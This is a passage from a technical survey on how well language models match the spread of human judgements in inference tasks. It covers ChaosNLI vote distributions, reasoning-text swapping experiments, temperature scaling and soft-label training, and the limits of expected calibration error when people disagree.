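Pooling the ratings of all eight models brought them closer to people's ratings, though not as close as the second human group's. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), a study of generic sentences such as "birds fly", found a similar benefit from averaging. In that study, models rated how common a feature is among members of a category. Single models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.38 and 0.85, while averages over groups of models reached 0.79 to 0.87. Averaging cancels some of the models' individual quirks but, as with human ratings, it can hide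 a split between them.

Kamath and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.6 but left it out of the main results. On a typical item, it gave the same number all 30 times. At low and medium effort, its output was always ten tokens (words or parts of words), so it had probably skipped the reasoning step. At high effort, only about 20% of responses came with a summary of reasoning.

### Thirty samples and thirty people

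The comparison of spread has a weakness, because thirty ratings from one model are not equivalent to one rating each from thirty people. In the terms of Chew and colleagues, ratings from different people vary because of their readings, habits and slips. Repeated samples from one model share the same tendencies, so their variation corresponds most closely to slips alone. The matching human experiment would ask one person the same question thirty times, with no memory of the earlier answers. That person's ratings might also be close together. No ProbCOPA participant rated the same item twice, so the data can't show whether a model's ratings vary less than an individual's.

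Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, raise the same objection. They describe variation between runs of a model as noise around one fixed judgement, and variation between people as real differences in interpretation. The two can also differ greatly in size. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered survey questions many times while playing the same persona. The variance between its answers was 12% of the variance among real people that the persona's description left unexplained. The figure ranged from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty towards leaders.

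The narrow spread of the models' ratings is unsurprising, so it is weak evidence that models judge likelihood differently from people. The mismatch in the medians is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on treating a model's samples as different people. A single rater can answer 50, and many human raters answered near the middle.

The human baseline is a demanding standard because it compares the medians of two groups. Suppose people's ratings of an item follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The medians of two groups of 28 people would differ by about 5 points on average, but a randomly chosen person would be about 16 points from the group's median. A model could therefore be three times as far from the first group's median as the second group's was and still be no further away than a typical person. Kamath and colleagues don't report how far individuals were from the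 median. But individual variation can't easily explain why all eight models moved away from the middle of the scale.

Researchers can use a model to predict a population's answers by sampling it repeatedly or by asking it directly how people's answers would be distributed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, tried both methods on newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their collection has 258 experiments on common-sense judgement, from causal reasoning to moral blame. With repeated sampling, the spread of answers was 72% of the human spread for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 10% for Claude Opus.

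Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to the distribution of human answers when asked to estimate it than when its own answers were sampled repeatedly. On text experiments, the median distance from the human distribution was 0.11 for the estimates and 0.29 for the repeated samples, where 0 is a perfect match. The samples were about as far off as an even spread over all possible answers, which had an average distance of 0.28. Two random halves of the human participants differed by 0.05.

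Other comparisons found similar results. Most general-purpose models in *BehaviorBench* (2026) were more accurate when they described the distribution of human answers than when their own answers were sampled to reproduce it, although models trained on behavioural data tended to show the opposite. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared the two methods in 120 settings and found that stated distributions better predicted how much annotators disagree, while repeated sampling better predicted the majority label. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) gives an extreme example of the difference between these goals. A model that always picks the most common human answer reproduces none of the disagreement, yet it can pass for human more often than real people do.

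Kamath and colleagues did not ask their models for distributions. Some of the same models might have predicted the spread of the ProbCOPA ratings fairly well if asked, as Hu and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

The newer models' average answers still differed from people's, though the choice between sampling people and sampling a model matters less for averages. Wu and colleagues measured agreement with R², the squared correlation between average human and model answers, where 1 is a perfect match. On text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 50 models tested, at 0.59, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.55. The human reference, estimated by comparing halves of the participants, was 0.93. To check whether unreliable data explained the gap, the researchers repeated 15 experiments with new participants. The new participants' averages had an R² of 0.84 with the original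 ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Being more extreme than people by a constant factor wouldn't lower R², because that kind of stretching doesn't change a correlation. The models must also have ordered or spaced some items differently. The scores are only indirect evidence about neutral items, because these experiments cover much more than inference from a premise. The models were released between April 2024 and April 2026, so the scores may not hold for later ones.

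### Ratings of particular words and constructions

Studies of single constructions can show more precisely where models' judgements differ from people's, because researchers can change one element of a sentence and see how the ratings change.

Brousse and Radpour's study of 60 sentences about abilities is the clearest case of a model getting the order right but exaggerating the ratings. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike isn't much of a baker, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. On a scale from 1 to 5, 108 people rated the ability of the person described at an average of 2.07 for "even" sentences and 4.31 for "only" sentences. Llama 3.3 70B's averages were 1.41 and 5.00. It chose the maximum for every "only" sentence on every run, and on a subset of the items its ratings barely changed when Brousse and Radpour varied the temperature from 0 to 2. However,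 putting two words in the right order is an easy test, and the result comes from only one model.

More extreme ratings don't always produce more extreme averages. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on 144 conditional sentences from an earlier psychology experiment, in which people had rated how acceptable each sentence was in a short scenario. People find a conditional most acceptable when its first half supports the second, as in "If Mark pulls the plug on his TV, then it will be turned off." They find "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" less acceptable, even if his TV is almost certain to work.

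Converted back to a scale from 0 to 100, people's average ratings were 69 for conditionals whose first half supported the second, 24 when the first half counted against the second, and 25 when it was irrelevant. The models' averages were close to people's for the last two types. For supporting conditionals, the models' averages ranged from 51 to 66 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

Llama 3.1 70B's average of 54 for supporting conditionals came from a mixture of very high and very low ratings, rather than from cautious ratings near the middle of the scale. The models' ratings generally clustered around a few values, whereas people's ratings covered the scale more continuously. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent over five runs, so the clusters weren't an accident of a single run. The human figures are less reliable for individual sentences, because some had only three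 raters.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) examines inferences in which a weaker word suggests that a stronger one doesn't apply. People who hear that John ate some cookies readily conclude that he didn't eat all of them, but they are less likely to conclude from "The coffee is warm" that it isn't hot. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. Cho tested six small models on 60 such word pairs, each in 100 sentences. The study recorded which of two readings a model preferred, not how likely the model rated each one, so it tests gradience only across items.

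Only some combinations of model and prompt produced gradual differences between word pairs. When the prompt offered both readings side by side, the two smallest Qwen2 models preferred readings such as "not hot" and "not excellent" for every word pair. Cho counts these readings as correct, so the models had almost perfect accuracy without any of the variation that people show. These readings were also option 1 in the prompts, so a model that favoured the first option would have got the same score.

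In a fourth study, the strongest models did not even preserve the order of the human ratings. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" seems to take for granted that Jack has a wetsuit, or at least that he has one if he dives. The researchers wrote 90 sentences of this form and varied how relevant the "if" clause was to the presupposition. 120 people and four models rated from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposition was to be true.

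People gave lower ratings when the first half of a sentence was irrelevant to the second, as in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit." GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave higher ones. Without extra context, GPT-5's average rose from 5.83 for relevant sentences to 6.53 for irrelevant ones, and Gemini's from 6.60 to 6.93. Two much smaller models were closer to people's ratings. Qwen 2.5 7B came closest to the human ordering of the items, though its rank correlation was only 0.25 without context and 0.38 with it. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest average error, at 1.14 points. GPT-5's ratings had no significant correlation with people's in either condition.

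Azin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 relied on the word "her" and ignored whether liking coffee has anything to do with owning a wetsuit. But its ratings also have a good justification. When the condition in the sentence is that Jack is a diver, a listener can take it to mean that he has a wetsuit if he dives. Coffee has no such link to wetsuits, so the natural conclusion is that Sara owns one whether or not she likes coffee. The theory behind the study predicts this reading, and participants had instructions to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable. People seem instead to have judged by how common wetsuits are.

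The models' explanations fit this interpretation. Azin and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4, check them against criteria from linguistic theory. With context included, GPT-5's explanations met 63% of the criteria and Gemini's met 61%. The explanations from Llama and Qwen, whose ratings were most like people's, met only 41% and 39%. The checks were imperfect, agreeing with two linguistics students about 79% of the time, and larger models may simply write better explanations.

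## Experiments that change how the model reasons or is trained

On ProbCOPA, models tended to generate longer reasoning on items that people disagreed about, but raising the reasoning effort did not detectably change their ratings. Neither finding shows whether the reasoning text affects the answer. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving one model's reasoning text to another.

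### Answers before and after reasoning

The study used ChaosNLI and seven open reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues recorded each model's scores for the answer letters twice, once before any reasoning and once after the full reasoning text. They turned the scores into label shares and compared these with the human votes. Three of the models had these results on MNLI:

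| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | JSD before | JSD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.4 | 67.2 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.7 | 67.2 | 0.095 | 0.077 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 70.5 | 61.4 | 0.077 | 0.083 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy on MNLI for five of the seven models but brought six of them closer to the human votes. The DeepSeek model lost six points of accuracy but still had the lowest JSD of all. A model can lose accuracy and still match the human votes closely because, where people split almost evenly between neutral and entailment, a small shift in the model's shares can make its top label wrong. On SNLI, accuracy rose for all seven models and JSD improved for six.

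Chen and colleagues define JSD as the Jensen-Shannon distance, but their figures look like its square, the divergence. If they were distances, the models would be about as close to the votes as a second group of 100 people, whose distance on MNLI was 0.070. A blind guess of an even split has an average distance of 0.302 on MNLI, so its average divergence is at least 0.09. If the figures are divergences, most of the models were only slightly closer to the votes than a blind guess before reasoning, and a little closer still after it.

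### Swapping the reasoning texts

Each of the seven models then answered after reading one model's texts at a time, including its own. JSD improved in nearly all 49 combinations, so one model's reasoning could bring another's answers closer to the human votes.

To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model reading it, Chen and colleagues used analysis of variance. They described the score of model *i* with texts from model *j* as

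yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average of all 49 scores, αᵢ is how far the reading model's average is from μ, βⱼ is the same for the source of the text, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. Squaring αᵢ, βⱼ and εᵢⱼ and adding each up over the 49 combinations gives three sums, which together equal the total variation. The share of the variation that each term explains is its sum divided by that total.

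Suppose one model scores 60% with text A and 70% with text B, and a second model scores 62% and 70%. The overall average is 65.5%. The two texts' averages (61% and 70%) are each 4.5 points from it, and the two models' averages (65% and 66%) are each half a point from it. Squaring these distances and adding them up over the four scores gives 81 for the text and 1 for the model. The scores' own squared distances from the overall average add up to 83, which leaves 1 that neither accounts for, so the text explains 81/83 of the variance, or 98%.

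In the actual results on MNLI, the text explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy and the reading model explained 0.1%. For JSD, the reading model explained 83.3% and the text 8.7%. For the rank correlation between the models' ordering of the labels and people's, the reading model explained 71.1% and the text 13.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text determines the top answer, while the model's own tendencies determine how it divides the remaining probability.

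The percentages describe where the differences came from but not how large they were. When the models read their own texts, their final accuracies on MNLI were between 61% and 69%, and their JSDs were between 0.072 and 0.083.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Chen and colleagues also cut each reasoning text at ten roughly evenly spaced points and had the models answer from the reasoning up to each point. On MNLI, the text explained 4% of the variance in accuracy at the halfway point, 38% after eight tenths, 65% after nine tenths and 99.5% at the end. It never explained more than 9% of the variance in JSD.

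The late jump probably occurs because most of these texts end with an explicit verdict, such as "So, A must be the correct choice", and the model only needs to repeat the letter. The 99.5% is therefore weak evidence that the argument itself changes the answer. The figure at nine tenths is more informative, though some texts may reveal their answer before that point.

### From scores to shares

Chen and colleagues divided the raw score for each answer letter by the sum of the three scores. The softmax, which gives the model's actual probabilities for the letters, exponentiates the scores before dividing. Because the raw scores were typically above 10, skipping that step makes the shares much more even than the model's probabilities.

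The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a model's scores on the Liddy item are 20 for entailment, 18 for neutral and 15 for contradiction, and that reasoning raises the entailment score to 30:

| | Shares by simple division (%) | JSD from the votes | Shares by softmax (%) | JSD from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 38, 34, 28 | 0.13 | 88, 12, 1 | 0.05 |
| After reasoning | 48, 29, 24 | 0.09 | 100, 0, 0 | 0.20 |

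Reasoning brought this model closer to people when its shares were calculated by simple division, but its real probabilities moved further from human judgements as it became certain of entailment. The seven models may not have behaved like this, but some of their improvement in JSD could have come from overly flat shares becoming less flat.

Simple division also makes the result depend on the overall level of a model's scores. Adding 10 to all three scores makes the divided shares more even but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If models differ in that level, this alone will make the choice of model explain some of the variance in JSD. Chen and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with a softmax at a temperature of 10, which removes the effect of the level, and the model still explained 77% of the variance and the text 13%. However, a temperature of 10 still makes the probabilities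 much more even (the 88% in the example becomes 41%).

The rank correlation is safer evidence because both conversions preserve the order of the labels. But it is a coarse measure. With three labels and no ties, it can take only four values, and once the text has fixed the top label, only the order of the other two can vary.

The analysis of variance is also limited because it assumes that the effects of model and text add up. The same model with the same text always gives the same scores, so the remaining variance comes from particular models responding differently to particular texts, not from random noise. For the rank correlation on MNLI, this remainder was 15.7% of the variance, more than the text explained by itself.

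### Flatter predictions and training on votes

Researchers had met the problem of flatness several years earlier, when they tried to correct models trained on single labels. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, found that RoBERTa's predictions on MNLI items from ChaosNLI had an average entropy of 0.41, compared with 0.73 for the human votes. (These figures use natural logarithms, so an even split has an entropy of 1.10.) They tried three corrections, each with a single setting chosen to match the human average:

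- Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same number before the softmax.
- Prediction smoothing takes a fixed amount of probability from the top label and spreads it equally over all three.
- Label smoothing does the same to the labels the model learns from.

They compared these with soft-label training, in which the model learns from the share of votes each label received on an item. To keep the number of human labels constant, they replaced 10,000 single-label training examples with 1,000 ChaosNLI items that had ten votes each. The table gives results on 500 other MNLI items. KL is the divergence in the Jensen-Shannon formula, and lower is better.

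| Correction | KL from the votes | Accuracy by majority label (%) | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.799 | 60.4 | 0.41 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.324 | 60.4 | 0.72 |
| Prediction smoothing | 0.347 | 60.4 | 0.72 |
| Label smoothing | 0.372 | 60.2 | 0.70 |
| Soft-label training | 0.179 | 69.0 | 0.89 |

Temperature scaling and the two kinds of smoothing mostly flattened the predictions. They more than halved KL without improving accuracy, and smoothing made the predictions uncertain on every item, even those people agreed on. On SNLI, the fit kept improving when Zhang and colleagues smoothed the predictions well beyond the human level of entropy. A model can therefore score better on distance by being more uncertain than people are.

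On contested items, smoothing also splits probability between entailment and contradiction more than people do. People often divide between neutral and one other label, but seldom between entailment and contradiction. The smaller of the entailment and contradiction shares averaged 0.03 in the human votes, 0.02 in the original predictions, 0.06 after smoothing and 0.04 after soft-label training.

Soft-label training improved the fit because the model learned which items divide people. Its mix of confident and uncertain predictions on SNLI resembled the human one, but its average entropy on MNLI was above the human level. The improvement also needed suitable data. In a longer version of the study, *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021), Zhang, Gong and Choi trained a model on 6,000 SNLI labels in the same way and tested it on MNLI. Its average distance from the votes was 0.339,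 worse than an even split across the labels.

Zhou and colleagues found that temperature scaling needs little human data. With full vote counts for 100 items, it cut RoBERTa's average distance on MNLI from 0.302 to 0.202, and with only ten items the distance was 0.196. Accuracy stayed at 63.2%. Averaging repeated predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, required no vote counts but reduced the distance only to 0.273.

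In one of their examples, a contested neutral item, the premise is that a professor began her career by clerking for a judge, and the hypothesis is that her career benefited from it. People chose neutral 66% of the time, entailment 33% and contradiction 1%. After temperature scaling, the model's probabilities were 59%, 31% and 10%. The neutral and entailment figures are close to the human ones, but scaling also put a tenth of the probability on contradiction, which hardly anyone chose.

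Training on human disagreement predates these studies. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) replaced less than 0.1% of the training data with label distributions and improved the test accuracy of three neural networks. *Embracing Ambiguity* (Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues, 2021) trained models on distributions estimated from existing datasets and brought their predictions closer to the ChaosNLI votes. For MNLI, *SHALA-LLM* lists these models at a distance of 0.223 and an accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 0.306 and 63.5% for the benchmark's single-label models. Accuracy fell even though the fit improved, which suggests that at least part of the better fit came from flatter predictions.

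### Adding explanations to the prompt

Personas, higher temperatures and panels of 32 models all fell well short of human distributions. Another approach is to give the model some evidence of how people read the item. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted models with four annotator explanations from VariErr for each of 341 MNLI items. They then compared the models' label shares with each item's 100 votes in ChaosNLI.

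The models sometimes treated phrases such as "do not mention" in explanations for neutral labels as support for contradiction, much as one LiveNLI worker had done. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested prompts that stated the annotator's label after each explanation, and these usually worked better.

Mixtral's average distance from the votes fell from 0.291 to 0.211 when the labels were included and each explanation had its own prompt. Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.262 to 0.253. But when Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each model's label shares, Llama's shares produced the better classifier, with an F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.57 for Mixtral's. Llama's shares stayed far from the votes because they were bunched near an even split, but they reflected the differences between items more faithfully.

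The researchers measured this with distance correlation, which compares every pair of items to see whether those with very different human votes also have very different model shares. Llama scored 0.81 and Mixtral 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and an even split on every item scores 0. The measure does not detect flattening, because a copy of the human distributions squeezed towards the middle would still score 1. A model that always swapped neutral with contradiction would also score 1. Distance correlation is therefore useful only alongside an ordinary distance measure.

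In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked whether models could write the explanations. They had each model list reasons for every label, then selected one reason for each annotator who had chosen that label. In a second version, they ignored the annotators and used one reason per label.

| Added to the prompt | Llama 3: distance | Llama 3: distance correlation | GPT-4o: distance | GPT-4o: distance correlation |
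|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.262 | 0.69 | 0.263 | 0.70 |
| Human explanations | 0.250 | 0.77 | 0.207 | 0.77 |
| Model explanations matched to human labels | 0.247 | 0.76 | 0.209 | 0.76 |
| One model explanation per label | 0.278 | 0.74 | 0.242 | 0.75 |

Model-written explanations worked as well as human ones when human labels guided the selection. With one reason per label, Llama's shares were spread more evenly across the labels and moved further from the human votes, but they tracked the differences between items better than with no explanations.

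Another test shows that relevant explanations do more than even out Llama's output. Chen and colleagues replaced the human explanations given to Llama with ones written for other items that had the same label. As they replaced more of them, the shares moved towards an even split and the fit became clearly worse. Relevant explanations written by a model left the pattern almost unchanged.

The method still needs human labels for every item. The four annotators' labels alone had a distance of 0.282 from the 100 votes, partly because four votes can only give shares in steps of 25%. Averaging those shares with an even split across the labels would be a fairer baseline, since it might reduce the distance without a language model.

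### Rewarding a match with the votes

*SHALA-LLM* instead trains a model to predict the votes without human labels in the prompt. The model is Qwen2.5-Omni, with 7 billion parameters, and it outputs a percentage for each label. For every training item it generates four such answers, and each earns a reward:

reward = (H(p) / log 3) × (1 − D)

H(p) is the entropy of the human votes, and D is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the answer and the votes. Dividing by log 3 scales the first factor to between 0 and 1. This factor is higher when the votes are more evenly split, so contested items earn larger rewards. For the Liddy item, the factor is 0.65. An answer of 60% entailment, 35% neutral and 5% contradiction would earn a reward of 0.60, while an answer of 100% neutral would earn 0.20. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

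The researchers split ChaosNLI at random, trained on 65% of the items and tested on 20%:

| Training | Distance from the votes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3 |
| Reward for probability on the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9 |
| Reward for matching the votes, without the entropy factor | 0.192 | 73.6 |
| Full method | 0.181 | 76.8 |

Training on the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its predictions further from the distribution of people's votes, because it learned to put nearly all the probability on one label. Rewarding the model for matching that distribution improved both accuracy and distance. Flatter predictions can't explain this improvement, because they fit badly where people agree, and the distance was about the same whether people agreed or disagreed.

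The extra benefit of the entropy factor is doubtful. Before updating the model, the training algorithm takes the rewards for the four answers to an item, subtracts their average from each, and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all four rewards by 0.65 also multiplies their average and standard deviation by 0.65, so the factor almost entirely cancels out. It does remove items with unanimous votes, whose rewards are all zero. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

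The untrained model already did fairly well on neutral and entailment items but recognised only 5% of contradictions. The full method raised this to 72%, so the improvement was not mainly on neutral items. Much older models also come close to the overall fit. Zhou and colleagues' best RoBERTa model, trained using vote counts for 100 items, had distances of 0.197 on MNLI and 0.181 on SNLI. *SHALA-LLM* reached 0.173 and 0.191 with about 2,000 such items, though the test sets differ.

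The trained model can still miss the human votes when people hold opposed readings, as one of the paper's published examples shows. The premise is that economists got tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection, and the hypothesis is that they got tired of both. Among people, 45% chose entailment, 38% contradiction and 17% neutral. The untrained model was certain of contradiction. The trained one gave neutral 50% and contradiction 30%, leaving 20% for entailment. This is clearly better than the untrained model's answer, but an even split across the three labels would have been half as far from the votes by total variation.

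## What low accuracy does and does not show about calibration

Models are less accurate on neutral and contested items than on others, but lower accuracy alone does not show that they lack graded judgement or are badly calibrated.

### What a human-like answerer would score

Suppose a program answers the Liddy item by drawing a label at random in the human proportions: 66% entailment, 32% neutral and 2% contradiction. Over many draws, it reproduces the raters' votes exactly. Its accuracy still depends on which label counts as correct, and a much cruder program can beat it:

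| Program | Matches the original label, neutral (%) | Matches the majority label, entailment (%) | Matches a randomly chosen rater (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws labels in the human proportions | 32 | 66 | 54 |
| Always answers entailment | 0 | 100 | 66 |
| Always answers neutral | 100 | 0 | 32 |

The 54% is the chance that two independent draws from these shares give the same label. Always giving the most popular answer scores higher, as it does for any uneven split, so a program can raise its accuracy by dropping the minority answers. Such low scores are normal on contested items. In the MNLI sample that Li, Yu and Li gave to their 32 models, two randomly chosen people would pick the same label only about 55% of the time.

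Many studies take the model's most probable label as its answer instead of drawing a label at random. A wrong answer is then more informative. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the human vote shares would always choose the majority label, so it would never be wrong. If a model is wrong, the total variation distance between its probabilities and the vote shares must be at least half the majority label's lead over the runner-up. That minimum is 0.17 on the Liddy item, only 0.04 on the item about there being no apologies, where 48 people chose entailment and 40 contradiction, and about 0.45 on the item about Adrin's pistols, where 94 chose entailment and 5 neutral. An error on an item where people agree is therefore good evidence that the model differs from them, while an error on a closely split item may reflect a very small difference. Models make many of their errors on closely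 split items.

Among the models that Nie and colleagues trained, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was the least accurate at predicting the majority label on both SNLI and MNLI, yet it had the lowest KL divergence from the human votes on both. KL heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a label that people chose, so DistilBERT's KL was probably lower because its predictions were less confident.

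### Expected calibration error

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, 90 should be correct. A model that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%, and one that is right 90% of the time is overconfident if its confidence is always 99%.

Good calibration doesn't require reading the sentences either. Entailment is the majority label on 46% of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. A program that gave every item a 46% probability of entailment, and less to each of the other labels, would be perfectly calibrated by that standard.

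The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 items with an average confidence of 90% and gets 48 (80%) right, then answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

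Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this measure fails on contested items if the majority label counts as the correct answer. They consider a model that copies the human vote shares exactly. Its top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence equals the majority's share. On a set of items like the Liddy item, it would be 66% confident and always right, so it would look underconfident by 34 points. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to be certain of entailment and give no weight to the third of raters who disagreed.

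They compared this ideal model with RoBERTa on the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. The last row of the table adds a program that is always certain of the majority label, whose figures follow from those of the ideal model:

| Model | Accuracy by majority label (%) | ECE by majority label | Average total variation distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
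| Exact copy of the human shares | 100 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always certain of the majority label | 100 | 0 | 0.25 |

By ECE, the exact copy of the human shares is the worst calibrated of the four, and the program with no gradience is perfectly calibrated. That program's outputs are only slightly closer to the human votes than those of RoBERTa, which gets a quarter of the items wrong.

The ideal model's ECE of 0.25 also means that the majority's share averages 75% on these items. One randomly chosen rater would therefore match the majority label about 75% of the time, so RoBERTa's accuracy of 74% is close to what a single person would score. (RoBERTa and the person may still miss different items.)

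Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) by almost four-fifths, but cut its distance from the human votes by only about a sixth. There were fewer very poor fits to the votes, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. RoBERTa's predictions went from more certain than the votes to less. The test was favourable to temperature scaling because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves.

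Baan and colleagues propose instead comparing the model's probabilities with the share of votes each label received on an item. They use total variation distance, the difference in entropy, and whether the model ranks the three labels in the same order as people. The entropy difference shows whether the model is too certain or too uncertain. On the Liddy item, a model certain of entailment has 1.03 bits too little entropy, and one that splits its probability evenly has 0.55 bits too much. The ranking test is stricter than accuracy, and RoBERTa passed it on 62% of items. These measures need many votes per item, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of vote shares can hide groups of raters who answer differently.

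### Scoring against a randomly chosen rater

Another solution is to keep ECE but change the label that counts as correct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a label drawn at random from each item's human votes to calculate ECE, and averages the result over 100 draws. A model that matches the share of human votes for each label is well calibrated by this measure, because it gives entailment 66% on items like the Liddy item, and a random rater chooses entailment 66% of the time.

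Whether temperature scaling appears to improve calibration can depend on which label is used to measure it. Tao and colleagues created three clusters of artificial data points, one of which had a true label split of 70 to 30. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against the majority label, but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against a random rater's label. On a contested item, a higher probability for the majority label always fits that label better, so the fitting favours more certainty. If the target is the vote shares, the best probability for the majority label is its share of the votes.

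They then tested two models trained on MNLI, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3, on the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Half the items served to fit the correction and the other half to test it:

| Correction | RoBERTa-large, ECE by a random rater (%) | DeBERTa-v3, ECE by a random rater (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 36.0 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Temperature fitted to vote shares | 3.2 | 3.5 |
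| Temperature fitted to one random vote per item | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Temperature fitted to smoothed majority labels | 4.2 | 2.7 |

More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did not help either. Fitting to one random vote per item worked as well as fitting to the full vote shares, so this kind of calibration needs few annotations.

The correction in the last row used no individual votes. It moved the same amount of probability away from the majority label on every item, so it contained no information about which items divide people, yet it gave DeBERTa-v3 a lower error than the full vote shares did. This is a reason for caution, because ECE averages over items with similar confidence, and a model that is overconfident on some and underconfident on others can still score well. After temperature scaling with majority labels, the gap between a model's confidence in its top label and the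 share of raters who chose that label was still 19 to 25 percentage points on a typical ChaosNLI item.

Low ECE is therefore weak evidence of gradience, even with a suitable label. Conversely, label shares close to the human votes do not show that a model's confidence matches how often it is correct, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their study of reasoning texts.

### One probability, several events

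Someone could defend ECE by the majority label as a fair answer to a different question. If a user wants to know whether most people would choose entailment on the Liddy item, 66% really is too low. Suppose the vote shares in the wider population are exactly 66, 32 and 2. The right probability then depends on the event:

- One randomly chosen person answers entailment: 66%.
- At least three of five people answer entailment: 78%.
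- Entailment gets the most votes from 100 people: over 99%.

Even a model with perfect information about the population would need to output all three numbers. If it output only one, it would look miscalibrated on the other two events.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar confusion between the two readings of a probability, as confidence in an answer and as the share of people expected to choose it. Calibration is usually explained by saying that an event with a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. This explanation fits both readings because "event" can mean either a correct prediction or a person choosing a label.

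A single distribution can't represent both a model's uncertainty and the disagreement it predicts among people without losing information. A user should probably ignore an even split that reflects the model's ignorance, but an even split that predicts human disagreement could be exactly right.

Baan and colleagues recommend using the label distribution for human variation and a separate mechanism for the chance of error, such as a second model that predicts when the first will fail. They recommend this partly because ordinary training fits one distribution to the labels in the data and gives the model no way to represent doubt about that distribution. The model can learn human variation only if the data contain it, though, and most NLI items have a single label.

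They make an exception for datasets whose instructions prescribe a single interpretation. For these datasets, the label probabilities don't need to match the variation between people, so developers can train them to express confidence. The finance and legal datasets come close to this case because their annotators followed a strict definition of entailment.

### Three targets for a graded judgement

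Whether a model's judgement is good also depends on the standard used. The judgement can be compared with at least three things: the distribution of human answers, the logically correct label, and how often the event actually happens.

The distribution of human answers is the natural target for anyone who wants models to understand text as readers do. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who share Manning's view of the task, also want models to pass on the uncertainty, so that each application can handle an inference that divides people in its own way. For example, a writing assistant could suggest a clearer sentence if it predicted that a third of readers would resist an inference.

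Logic is a better standard for a contract or a proof, where the reader needs to know what the text guarantees. Each item then has one correct label, so calibration can be measured in the ordinary way and Baan and colleagues' objection doesn't apply. Human votes can be a poor target for such items. Psychologists have found that people often accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and people averaged only 53% on the syllogism test described earlier.

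Strict logic fails to capture most of the gradience in everyday inferences. On the Liddy item, a perfect logician would be certain that the answer is neutral and so would disagree with two-thirds of the raters.

Someone who has to act on an estimate cares most about real frequencies. A farmer wants to know how often crops die in a drought rather than how many crowdworkers expect them to. By this standard, a likelihood rating of 80 is calibrated if about 80% of the hypotheses with that rating are true.

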